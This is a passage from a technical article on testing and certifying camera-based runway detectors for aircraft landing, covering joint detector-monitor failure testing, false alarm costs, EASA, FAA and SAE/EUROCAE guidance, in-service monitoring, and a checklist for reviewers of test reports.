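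$$\hat{m} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i\, v_i}{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}$$

If the search never finds a group of failures, that group is missing from both sums. In the haze example, a tester who collected failures only in clear air would measure a miss rate of 0.1%, while the true rate is about 10%. Artificial errors, such as corners shifted by a fixed distance, can produce the same false confidence.

A better plan is to run the detector and monitor together and count an approach as a failure only if the guidance is wrong and no alarm sounds. The tester then doesn't have to multiply two probabilities or assume that they are independent, and can search for conditions in which both fail. The event is very rare, but 30 million approaches are feasible in simulation. The simulation gap would still apply, and would also include any difference between how the monitor responds to simulated and real images.

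### What false alarms cost

A monitor could catch every failure by rejecting every image, so its miss rate means little without its false alarm rate. A false alarm rate that seems low per image can be far too high per approach. If a monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 images and its errors are independent, 59% of approaches with 900 images would have at least one false alarm. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove most of these, but would also delay the warning when the guidance is wrong.

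Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects the guidance on 1% of approaches. An airline with 400 flights a week would have about 208 false alarms a year, but only about two real detector failures if the detector fails on one approach in 10,000. Pilots who get a hundred false alarms for each real one may start to ignore the alarms. If the system lands the aircraft without a pilot, each false alarm means another attempt or a switch to a different source of guidance.

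False alarms also count towards the limit on lost guidance. Thys and colleagues allow the whole navigation system to lose guidance on one approach in 10,000. If the camera were the only source of guidance, a monitor that raised false alarms on 1% of approaches would exceed this limit a hundredfold. The same monitor would be acceptable where satellite navigation is working and the camera is allowed to be unavailable on one approach in ten. Dario and colleagues conclude that with the monitors they tested, the system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

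### What regulators ask for

A failure estimate is necessary but not sufficient under EASA's guidance. Christensen and colleagues summarise the guidance as saying that an applicant must provide a quantified bound on how well the network will perform on new data, verify the network against its requirements, and show that it stays stable and robust throughout the operational domain. They add that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives, because no finite test set can establish that a network is correct on every possible input.

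The guidance dates from March 2024, when EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on AI. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act under human oversight (Level 2). A system that lands an aircraft with little or no human intervention would be Level 3. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third issue of the concept paper and further work on advanced automation among the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027.

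EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. In its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, EASA aims to make AI in aviation trustworthy in response to the European Union's AI Act. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications and ways to comply with them, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply this framework to each area of aviation.

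The industry standard is meant to set out how to develop and approve aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International calls it ARP6983, and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In August 2025, the two organisations gave June 2026 as the target for publication (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Christensen and colleagues still describe the standard as forthcoming in their 2026 paper, under the number AS6983. EUROCAE lists a target date of June 2027 for a supporting document (*WG-114*). Such dates often slip, so an applicant should check which versions are in force before planning a test around either document.

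In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in August 2024. Paul and colleagues report that the FAA and NASA are considering an alternative route for software that existing standards do not suit. The applicant would have to show three "overarching properties": that the specified behaviour is what people want from the system, that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and that any parts not needed for that behaviour cause no unacceptable harm.

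Their report applies these properties to neural networks. The FAA sponsored the report but does not treat it as policy. In July 2026, its open questions still included how to quantify a network's failure probability, as engineers do for ordinary sensors. A developer who brings a sampling estimate to the FAA should therefore expect to negotiate how much weight the agency will give it.

Neither company's account of the two most detailed industry efforts describes an approved detector, so these efforts do not provide a precedent for approval. Daedalean's work with the FAA was a research project that ended in September 2021, and one of its aims was to inform future policy. Xwing's published certification argument used a detector that did not meet its target, and Joby later bought the company's autonomous flight business.

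### Collecting evidence in service

Testing should continue after approval, because ordinary flights are the best source of evidence about real cameras and unlisted conditions. Failures can be hard to recognise on these flights because no alarm sounds when the monitor misses one. The operator therefore has to look for them, for example by comparing the position estimated from the camera with the recorded satellite-navigation position after every landing.

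People cannot check all the images. Balduzzi and colleagues estimated that 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label a million images, which an aircraft could record in 46 hours. The same team would need more than three years to label 30,000 approaches at 900 images each. An automatic comparison can pick out suspicious approaches for people to review. They should also review a random sample of the rest to find errors that the comparison missed.

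The operator should decide in advance how many failures will lead to the detector's withdrawal. Suppose the limit is four failures in 10,000 approaches, which an airline with 400 flights a week would make in 25 weeks. A detector that fails at the budgeted rate of one in 10,000 has a 1.9% chance of reaching the limit. The chance is 99% if the failure rate has risen tenfold, but only 35% if it has tripled. Even a well-chosen limit can therefore leave a detector in service for months after it has exceeded its budget.

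Graded measurements can give an earlier warning. If the system starts locking on to runways at shorter distances, or the monitor raises alarms more often at one airport, the operator can investigate before an approach fails. Records should include the camera and software version, so that engineers can tell whether the detector or its surroundings changed.

### What a reviewer should look for

A report should give separate upper confidence bounds for simulation and real flight. In the earlier example of 50 paired flights, the bound for simulation was well within the budget, but the bound for real flight was 5.8%.

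The reviewer also needs enough detail to judge what each number covers:

| Item | What the report should contain | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | A rule for whole approaches, fixed before the test, with separate results for missed, false and misplaced runways | The report compares a miss rate for single images with a budget per approach |
| Operational model | The source of each frequency, and the result recalculated with different values for the uncertain ones | The report gives ranges without frequencies, or a distribution with no data behind it |
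| Independent units | The number of different days, runways and cameras, as well as approaches | Thousands of images come from a few flights |
| Bound | The upper confidence bound, its confidence level, the number of failures, and how many versions the developer tested | The report gives only a best estimate, or a rare-event result with no check for missed failure regions |
| Simulator evidence | Real approaches paired with simulated ones, the number of disagreements, and the bound that follows | The only evidence is that the images look realistic |
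| Runtime monitor | The number and causes of the detector failures used to test it, and its false alarms per approach | The test used only artificial errors, or assumed that the detector and monitor fail independently |
| Exclusions | Every condition left out, how often it occurs, and how the crew or aircraft will recognise it | The developer removed a condition after failures there and did not run a new test |
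| In-service monitoring | Who reviews the recordings, how they find failures without an alarm, and how many failures lead to withdrawal | The plan sets no limit, or counts only the failures that pilots report |
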